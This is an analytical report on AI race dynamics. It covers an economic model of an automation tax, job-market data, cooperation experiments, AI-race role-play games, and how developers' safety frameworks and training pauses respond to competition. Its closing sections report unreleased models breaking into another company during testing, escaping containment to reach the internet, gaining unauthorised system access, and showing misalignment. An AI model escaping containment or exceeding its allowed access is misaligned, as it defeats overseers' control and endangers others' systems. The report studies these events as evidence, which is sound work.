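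Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the savings to the sector as spending, but most of that spending goes to other firms. Of each dollar a firm shared, workers would spend 50 cents in the sector, and 5 cents of that would return to the firm, so no firm would share profits voluntarily.

Bargaining between a firm and its own workers could produce severance pay, which would make automation more expensive and replace some of the lost spending. But it cannot account for all the sales that rivals lose, because rivals take no part in it. Bargaining between firms would address those losses. If nine firms could bind themselves to an agreement, each would gain 0.051 instead of 0.012. However, the tenth would gain 0.100 by staying out and only 0.061 by joining.

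Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why a full agreement would fail. Each member gains by cheating, and each firm's contribution to the damage is too small to be worth negotiating over. Rivals cannot observe how far a firm has automated, and punishment comes too late because automation is hard to reverse. An enforceable agreement among all ten firms would work as well as a tax, so their claim that only a tax closes the gap depends on these obstacles preventing such an agreement.

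The tax equals l(1 − 1/N), the sales that each automated task costs the firm's rivals. It works because it lowers the return on automating each additional task, and because a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival could not see. One country's tax might push automation abroad, so the paper suggests international coordination or border charges, like those in carbon policy.

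Whether firms would support the tax depends on who gets the revenue. If the government kept it, each firm would end up 0.049 per task worse off than with no automation. If the government returned it to the firms in equal shares, each would gain the full 0.061. The paper's preferred use of the revenue is spending on displaced workers. If all workers received it as a flat payment, their spending would leave firms with a gain of about 0.006, which is less than they earn by racing. Firms might therefore oppose the tax even if they were in a true prisoner's dilemma that it would end.

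In the model, a subsidy of 31.5% of a wage for each task that a worker still performs would have the same effect on automation as the automation tax, while a general cut in the tax on profits would have no effect on it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a new bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million, is exploring changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people working.

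### Where the money goes

In the baseline model, owners spend none of their profits on the sector's product, so any shift of income from wages to profits reduces sales. The paper relaxes this assumption in an extension. If owners spent 30 per cent of their profits in the sector, firms would automate 65.2 per cent of tasks instead of 66.5, and the joint optimum would remain at 35. The change is small because each firm would still bear only about a seventh of the loss.

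In that extension, a firm still pays 0.3 of a wage for AI for every automated task, and none of this money returns to the sector as sales. In a whole economy, whoever receives that money spends part of it. Owners' savings can also finance purchases, such as data centres, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending weakens. The model contains none of these mechanisms, so it probably overstates the fall in demand for any given number of layoffs.

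Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their single-sector estimate is conservative because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in all the others. This is a good argument about the total harm, but it implies that firms would have to cooperate across industries. Workers rarely spend half their income on one industry's products. If they spent 5 per cent, firms would automate 69.7 per cent of tasks, only about three points more than the sector's joint optimum of 66.5 per cent. Most of the lost sales would fall on other industries, and an agreement within the sector would not account for them.

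The model accounts for new tasks for displaced workers through η, the share of lost income that those tasks replace. The paper accepts that earlier technologies often led eventually to better-paid work, but cites evidence that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey projection, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If these estimates are right, η could be low for years before it rises. The model covers a single period, so it cannot show that change, though the paper says the tax should shrink as workers adjust.

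Falling wages would narrow the gap between actual and optimal automation more than owners' spending would. In the paper's example with seven firms, fixed wages lead to 65 per cent automation when the optimum is 35 per cent. If wages fall as firms automate, automation is about 44 per cent and the optimum about 26 per cent. Wages could close the gap completely only by falling close to the cost of AI, which would impoverish the workers who kept their jobs. Allowing firms to enter and leave the market does not generally remove the gap either.

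The paper also measures income in money rather than in what the money buys. In the baseline, firms produce as much as before and sell it for less, so their customers gain part of what the firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output, but the same problem affects the baseline.

### What has happened to jobs

Several companies have attributed large job cuts to AI. The paper cites Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and AI was a stated main reason in more than half of the cases.

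Executives have an obvious reason to blame layoffs on AI rather than admit bad planning. Quartz (2026) reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both admitted hiring too many people during the pandemic. Laid-off technology workers had been in their jobs for about two years on average, which fits a reversal of pandemic hiring.

The broader figures show slower hiring more than layoffs. In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The study found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level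 share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The last comparison is the best evidence in the report that AI is involved, because a general slowdown would probably have affected entry-level hiring elsewhere too. The figure of 1.5 million is less informative. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. It also depends on the trend used to calculate it. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, extended growth from 2015 to 2019 and got about 3 million missing jobs. Any trend from those years may now be too high, because the working-age population has stopped growing (Levanon, *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, 2026).

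The decline in white-collar jobs began long before AI threatened wider losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), which counts against AI as the only explanation. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* draws on a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46 per cent reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent reported less, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages count employers, not jobs, so a few large firms that stopped hiring could outweigh many small ones that each hired one more person.

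Customer support is the clearest case of displacement. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call-centre employment at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no year-on-year falls since 2009. Before ChatGPT's launch, call-centre employment in middle-income countries followed the same trend as other office work. Since then, it has stalled or declined while other office work there has kept growing. This comparison largely rules out causes that would affect all office work in a country, such as a recession.

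The decline is not universal. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) describes continuing growth in the Philippines, and *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) reports rising call-centre employment overseas. If companies are moving work to cheaper countries as well as automating it, there can be growth in some of those countries even as the global total falls.

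Revelio Labs also has figures relevant to η. Of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who move to other jobs, only 10.8 per cent go into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent. Half take other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many of these workers therefore replace only part of their income, as the model assumes, but those who find work quickly probably replace much more than the 30 per cent in the example.

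### The claim that firms adopt too slowly

Ryan McManus takes the opposite view, that companies outside the AI industry need to speed up (Lichtenberg 2026, *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*). He heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors and runs a business that advises boards on AI. He blames the delay on a shortage of skilled people, caution and self-protection, and warns slow companies that their competitors will not wait.

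Texas firms are adopting AI quickly. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that two-thirds of the Texas firms the bank surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. These figures don't measure how many workers AI has replaced, since a firm may use AI widely without changing its staffing.

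McManus's advice is consistent with the model. In the example, a firm that automated 35 per cent of its tasks would earn more by automating faster, whatever its rivals did, but all ten firms would earn less if they all followed this advice. To show that firms as a group adopt AI too slowly, McManus would need evidence that faster adoption raises their combined profits, or that displaced workers move to better-paid jobs.

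His main example is Ford, which made a different mistake by overestimating its own saving, s. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired engineers to train the systems and mentor younger staff. It has since returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. Ford bore the loss itself, and better judgement by managers or the board could have prevented it without cooperation from rivals.

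### What the job figures cannot show

All these figures are compatible with ordinary cost-cutting, in which firms need fewer workers and no firm loses sales. The trap also requires one firm's displaced workers to buy less from other firms, reducing those firms' profits. Job counts do not measure that effect. Hiring data are especially unsuitable because a person no company hired leaves no record of a lost wage or of the income that replaced it.

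There is little sign so far of a collapse in total spending. The rest of the US economy added about six times as many jobs as white-collar industries lost, and Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes the core white-collar industries as still expanding economically. Standard statistics may also undercount the jobs that replace old ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* finds that new technologies create work that these statistics capture poorly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is still too small for the effect they model to be visible, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

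They propose looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. They would start with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where regulatory reports make adoption and revenue unusually visible. But the test could miss the trap. In the worked example, firms earn 0.012 more per task than before automation, so their profits rise even though they have lost most of the possible gain. Profits could also fall for other reasons, such as a price war that passes savings on to customers or a series of expensive failures like Ford's.

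A more direct test would compare firms whose customers include many displaced workers with similar firms whose customers include few. If the first group lost sales after layoffs at other companies, and the loss was large relative to what those companies saved, firms adopting AI would have evidence that they share an interest in slowing down.

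## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Models of AI races and automation assume that each company does whatever benefits it most. Experimenters can test that assumption by giving people a similar choice, for real money or in a role-play, and changing one rule at a time.

### Talking, punishing and watching

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma and from public goods games, in which each member of a group can keep some money or pay it into a pot that benefits everyone. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to predict how people play. It does worst at predicting the effect of conversation. Players who can talk to each other cooperate more, although a purely self-interested player should ignore promises because there is no penalty for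 breaking them.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measurements of how much communication increases cooperation and found an average d of 1.01. This d is the difference between average cooperation with and without communication, divided by the typical spread between participants. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a d of 1.01 means that a random player who could communicate would cooperate more than a random player who could not about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if communication made no difference. The average d was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

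*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) compared six decades of experiments with about 230,000 participants. It also pooled studies that changed a single feature of a game. The table shows the pooled results, from the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*. The last column is the range in which the effect in a new setting should fall 95 per cent of the time.

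| Change to the game | Average effect on cooperation (d) | Studies | Range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is possible | 0.60 | 91 | −0.64 to 1.84 |
| Rewards are possible | 0.46 | 20 | −0.88 to 1.79 |
| Players can communicate | 0.46 | 76 | −0.69 to 1.62 |
| Players move in turn, not all at once | 0.11 | 33 | −1.09 to 1.30 |
| Payoffs are real, not hypothetical | 0.15 | 14 | −0.27 to 0.57 |
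| The group is larger | −0.35 | 60 | −1.36 to 0.66 |
| Interests conflict more sharply | −0.49 | 43 | −1.37 to 0.39 |

The ranges are more useful than the averages for predicting what AI companies would do, because they imply that in roughly one setting in five, communication would leave cooperation unchanged or reduce it. Communication helped most where the players' interests conflicted most sharply. Across studies, the benefit came from two-way discussion. One-way messages did no detectably better than silence, and a chief executive's public call for restraint is closer to a one-way message than to a discussion.

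Talking probably works because players care about more than money. Suppose a player would get 4 by racing alone and 3 from joint restraint. If breaking a promise feels worse than losing 1, keeping it becomes the better choice as long as the other player keeps it too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A chief executive may feel the same reluctance, but shareholders who never made the promise do not, and their board can replace the chief executive.

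When a game is an assurance game from the start, talking should help even selfish players. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* tested this with a stag hunt in which college students had to learn the payoffs by playing repeatedly. Those who could communicate cooperated more.

Punishment has a somewhat larger average effect than communication. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 measurements from 76 papers and found an effect size (d) of 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that could be due to chance. It included only games in which individuals always earned more by not cooperating, so these results apply to true dilemmas. Whether the players or a central authority imposed the penalties made no clear difference. Han and colleagues' simulations of safety promises had a similar result.

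Penalties worked better when the punisher had to pay to impose them, perhaps because paying looks like a sincere attempt to protect the group. They also worked better when the same people kept playing together, as the few leading AI developers do. But Balliet and colleagues measured only whether cooperation rose, and they warn that monitoring and punishing people can cost so much that the group gains little.

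In these dilemmas, there is much better evidence for penalties than for simply letting players see what others do. Jin and colleagues had planned to measure the effect of telling players about each other's choices, but dropped the analysis because the researchers classifying the studies disagreed too often. The closest substitute compares games where players move in turn, so that later players can see earlier moves, with games where everyone moves at once. The estimated effect is 0.11, but the true effect could easily be zero. The effect of punishment, by contrast, comes from comparing games that should differ only in whether punishment is possible.

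Students made up most of the samples, but they cooperated about as much as other people did. Paying participants real money also made little difference. Neither result covers stakes of billions of dollars, or directors deciding what to do with other people's money. The analysis also excluded games between people who knew each other, and the heads of the main AI developers do know each other. Their familiarity might make trust easier between some of them and harder between others.

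### "If I don't, someone else will"

A common defence of racing is that refusing to take part changes nothing, because somebody else will do the same work. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on whether markets weaken people's scruples in this way. Participants watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. Some then chose on their own whether to take €10 or save a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. The choices had real consequences, although the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died.

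In Falk and Szech's experiment, 46 per cent of the 124 people who chose alone took money to let a mouse be killed. In the two-person market, 72 per cent of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less in at least one of ten rounds. According to the abstract, reproduced in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), prices for a life fell "tremendously" in a market with more traders. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral standards. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), Breyer and Weimann replied that the results supported the opposite conclusion.

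Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a simpler problem. People in the market had ten rounds in which they could give up a mouse's life, while those who chose alone had only one. They ran a new version with 666 students in Zurich, 404 of whom made the main choices. Instead of a mouse's life, the students could give up a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India, in return for a share of 20 francs. Some decided alone and some bargained in pairs, for either one round or ten. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less in at least one round.

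| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The market made almost no difference, and the small gap over ten rounds could be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because the researchers counted anyone who gave in even once in ten rounds as willing. Measured by each person's median price instead, the ten-round figure was 57 per cent in both settings.

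Participants did not become steadily less moral over the ten rounds either. Among those who decided alone, about 40 per cent named the same price every time. Of the rest, 89 per cent would take 10 francs or less in their least scrupulous round, but only 42 per cent would in their most scrupulous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another. An AI developer makes a similar decision for each new model. A company that usually waits for its safety tests could still cause a disaster if it once released a dangerous model without waiting.

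Neither two-person market tests the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway, because either person could save the mouse or the donation by refusing to trade. Testing it requires a market with other traders who can step in, and Bartling and colleagues did not repeat Falk and Szech's larger market. Even in that market, a falling price would not prove that anyone's values had changed, because buyers deal with whichever seller asks for least. Similarly, the least cautious AI developer could set the pace even if all the others kept their scruples.

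### A two-player race for a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

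Players who won or tied could then lose everything. This risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each when the maximum was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent, compared with 59 each if both always chose safe development. Even so, people in the 90 per cent group often chose unsafe development.

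The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that those who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. The main findings come from exploratory analyses the researchers ran afterwards, so they need repeating in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. This suggests that at least some people would hold back if their rival did, as in an assurance game. But it also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player may copy a rival's restraint to avoid later retaliation.

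The evidence is weaker on the effect of falling behind, which the paper is named for. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

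The design also makes cutting corners very attractive. The experiment has the same winner-takes-all prize as the evolutionary models of AI races, which one of its two researchers, The Anh Han, co-wrote. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round in nine is enough to win all 100 points, though few real companies could win a whole market with so small a lead. Even in the highest-risk group, that one unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99.

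Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules. Because no group played alone, the experiment cannot measure how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused, although the paper recommends reducing competitive pressure. One player's recklessness did not put the other at risk of a setback, so the experiment also leaves out the shared danger that might give real developers a reason to cooperate.

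### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Role-play exercises include more of the politics but allow less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams choose policies and divide their AI research effort, in secret if they like, and a facilitator decides what happens. The game progresses towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

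Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies (four sessions), insurers (two), and think tanks or charities (seven), as well as students. Five larger sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 39 of the 43 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

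When the companies' research was public, a race between them almost always developed. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but those pursuing the most advanced AI tended to put most of their own research into capabilities and either left safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to release such an AI whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and no team ever did.

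Many players knew about the dangers, but the game gave them little reason to wait. Teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn, when delay meant giving up their chance of winning. If the release went badly, they lost nothing outside the game. Players also acted as they thought a technology company would, so their choices may reflect the reputation of such companies more than what real directors would do.

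The designers built much of the race into the rules by deliberately making AI progress faster than they expected in reality and having companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The three people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They describe most behaviour as "common" or "usual" rather than giving a count, so the paper can't be used to estimate how often players cut back on safety.

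Cooperation was rare and usually came from governments. The Chinese team would take over its technology company, or the American team would partner with one. Hurried deals near the end usually failed. In the sessions that went best, players agreed early on the danger, built trust over several turns, and made treaties that let them check on each other. Pausing before the most advanced systems arrived also helped. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the final AI was safe.

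Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. The facilitator also told the parties how easy cheating would be, based on the effort they had put into verification. The benefit of verification was therefore partly built into the rules, but the players chose whether to put effort into it, and they rarely gave priority to auditing the companies.

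## How AI developers have behaved under competition

In the role-play sessions, no team that was about to release a transformative AI chose to wait. Actual developers have waited several times, but they have also weakened safety promises and named their rivals as the reason. They usually date and explain these decisions in public, so outsiders can check whether a competitor moved first. The explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company can blame competition for a change it wanted anyway.

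### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made their frameworks depend partly on what other developers do.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that precautions protect society only if all the relevant companies take them.

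OpenAI followed with a revised *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place (Fortune, 2025). The revised version uses two levels of capability. "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability creates a new kind of risk. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

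Under a new exception, OpenAI can lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

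These conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI's safeguards have to be better only than the careless company's, so the minimum depends on the worst rival. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as that rival behaves worse, because one more poorly protected model adds less to the existing danger. Every other developer could reason the same way, and the small increases in risk would accumulate.

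Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the exception. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when that risk changes the group's conclusion.

Anthropic made the largest change, on 24 February 2026. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with a list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a list of stricter recommendations for the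 whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's own commitments differ from the industry standard mainly for later dangers. Anthropic expects to meet the standard on its own for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. The industry standard would probably also require security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

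An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, mostly for models it classes as "highly capable", roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
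| One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under the second promise, Anthropic would behave like a player in an assurance game, holding back if it has strong evidence that all the others are doing so. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where even one serious competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to race would be greatest. The appendix was still in the version that took effect in July 2026.

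Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Its concern that pausing alone could make the public less safe differs slightly from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company fears for its own profits. The argument holds only if the public is safer with Anthropic leading than with its rivals leading, which is close to the belief that one's own company should win.

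Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for what a rival might do in future. In the announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It gives three reasons for the change: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard to achieve alone. As an example of the third problem, it cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was not yet possible and would probably need government help. A monopolist would have faced the first and third problems too, but it could have waited for solutions without losing ground.

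Anthropic put more weight on competition when it spoke to journalists. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost. According to Semafor, one executive objected to making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

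Anthropic had loosened the policy before without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent tests left less time for thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users. Competition may also have influenced these decisions, but a policy can weaken for other reasons.

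The 2026 change may also have made later promises less useful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. If a rival shares that view, a promise by Anthropic to slow down gives it little reason to do the same.

### Shorter tests and late documents

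The evidence on testing time is thinner. The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now had days to do their work, whereas GPT-4's testers had months.

A shorter review is not necessarily worse, because automation could explain some of the time saved. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and adds slower expert studies where its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. But some questions take a long time to answer. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Faster releases make this problem worse even if companies keep running all their tests.

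Developers have also released models without the usual safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company blamed competitors. Pressure to release quickly is a plausible cause, but the companies may have completed their safety tests before release.

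### Slowing down without the others

Anthropic's February 2026 argument implies that a developer that pauses alone will lose its place to less careful rivals. OpenAI provided a partial test of this claim six months later.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework has an exception for when rivals are careless, but OpenAI did not use it.

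On 18 August, OpenAI announced limits on its model training and research after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many research tasks until they met a higher security standard. Smaller training runs continued.

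OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how much money it cost. It says its new monitoring system uses extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use when they run. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because OpenAI does not monitor everything it runs. The company will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

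The commercial damage seems to have been small. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). It had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Demand was then so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, to save computing power for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). This suggests that customers had not left during the delay. The shortage also means that some of the computing power used for monitoring might otherwise have served paying customers.

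Anthropic did not join the pause. On 14 August it had published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the companies had reversed their usual roles. Anthropic continued as before rather than speeding up to exploit the delay. There is no clear public evidence that any rival sped up, though a company that did would have little reason to announce it.

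OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its containment had again failed, and a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger defences in place when it resumed, including training environments with no internet connection. OpenAI has since said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but that summary does not estimate how large the disadvantage was.

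These pauses disprove the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they are much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for long. The two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and a company that is several months ahead can pause for that long without losing its lead.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and the company was losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. When continuing is that dangerous for the company itself, slowing down can be its best choice whatever its rivals do, as in the high-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The pause is therefore little evidence of what a company would do about a danger that fell mainly on outsiders.

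Anthropic showed a different kind of restraint in April 2026, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up. Any loss did not deter investors, who valued the company at close to $1 trillion in a funding round not long before June (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

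A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but AI development need not slow, because the developer can still use the model in its own research and to train a successor. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems. A strong model could therefore help its developer stay ahead even if customers cannot buy it, and restricting a release may hurt a company much less than pausing training.

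Some outsiders also doubt the motive. Scientific American reports the suspicion that alarming announcements are a business strategy, partly because Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown only days after confidentially filing to go public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine. Whatever its motive, Anthropic did withhold a model from the public market for about two months when it could have sold it.

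### Different decisions in the same market

Competition left OpenAI and Anthropic some choice about safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not, although both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If competition forced every developer to cut the same corners, their decisions should have been similar.

But OpenAI and Anthropic had different models and faced different problems, so they might have reached different decisions even if they were equally cautious. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI's model had escaped from its test environment, whereas Anthropic's models had gained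 unauthorised access to other systems after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection, according to Axios.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders expected competition to also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works through hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

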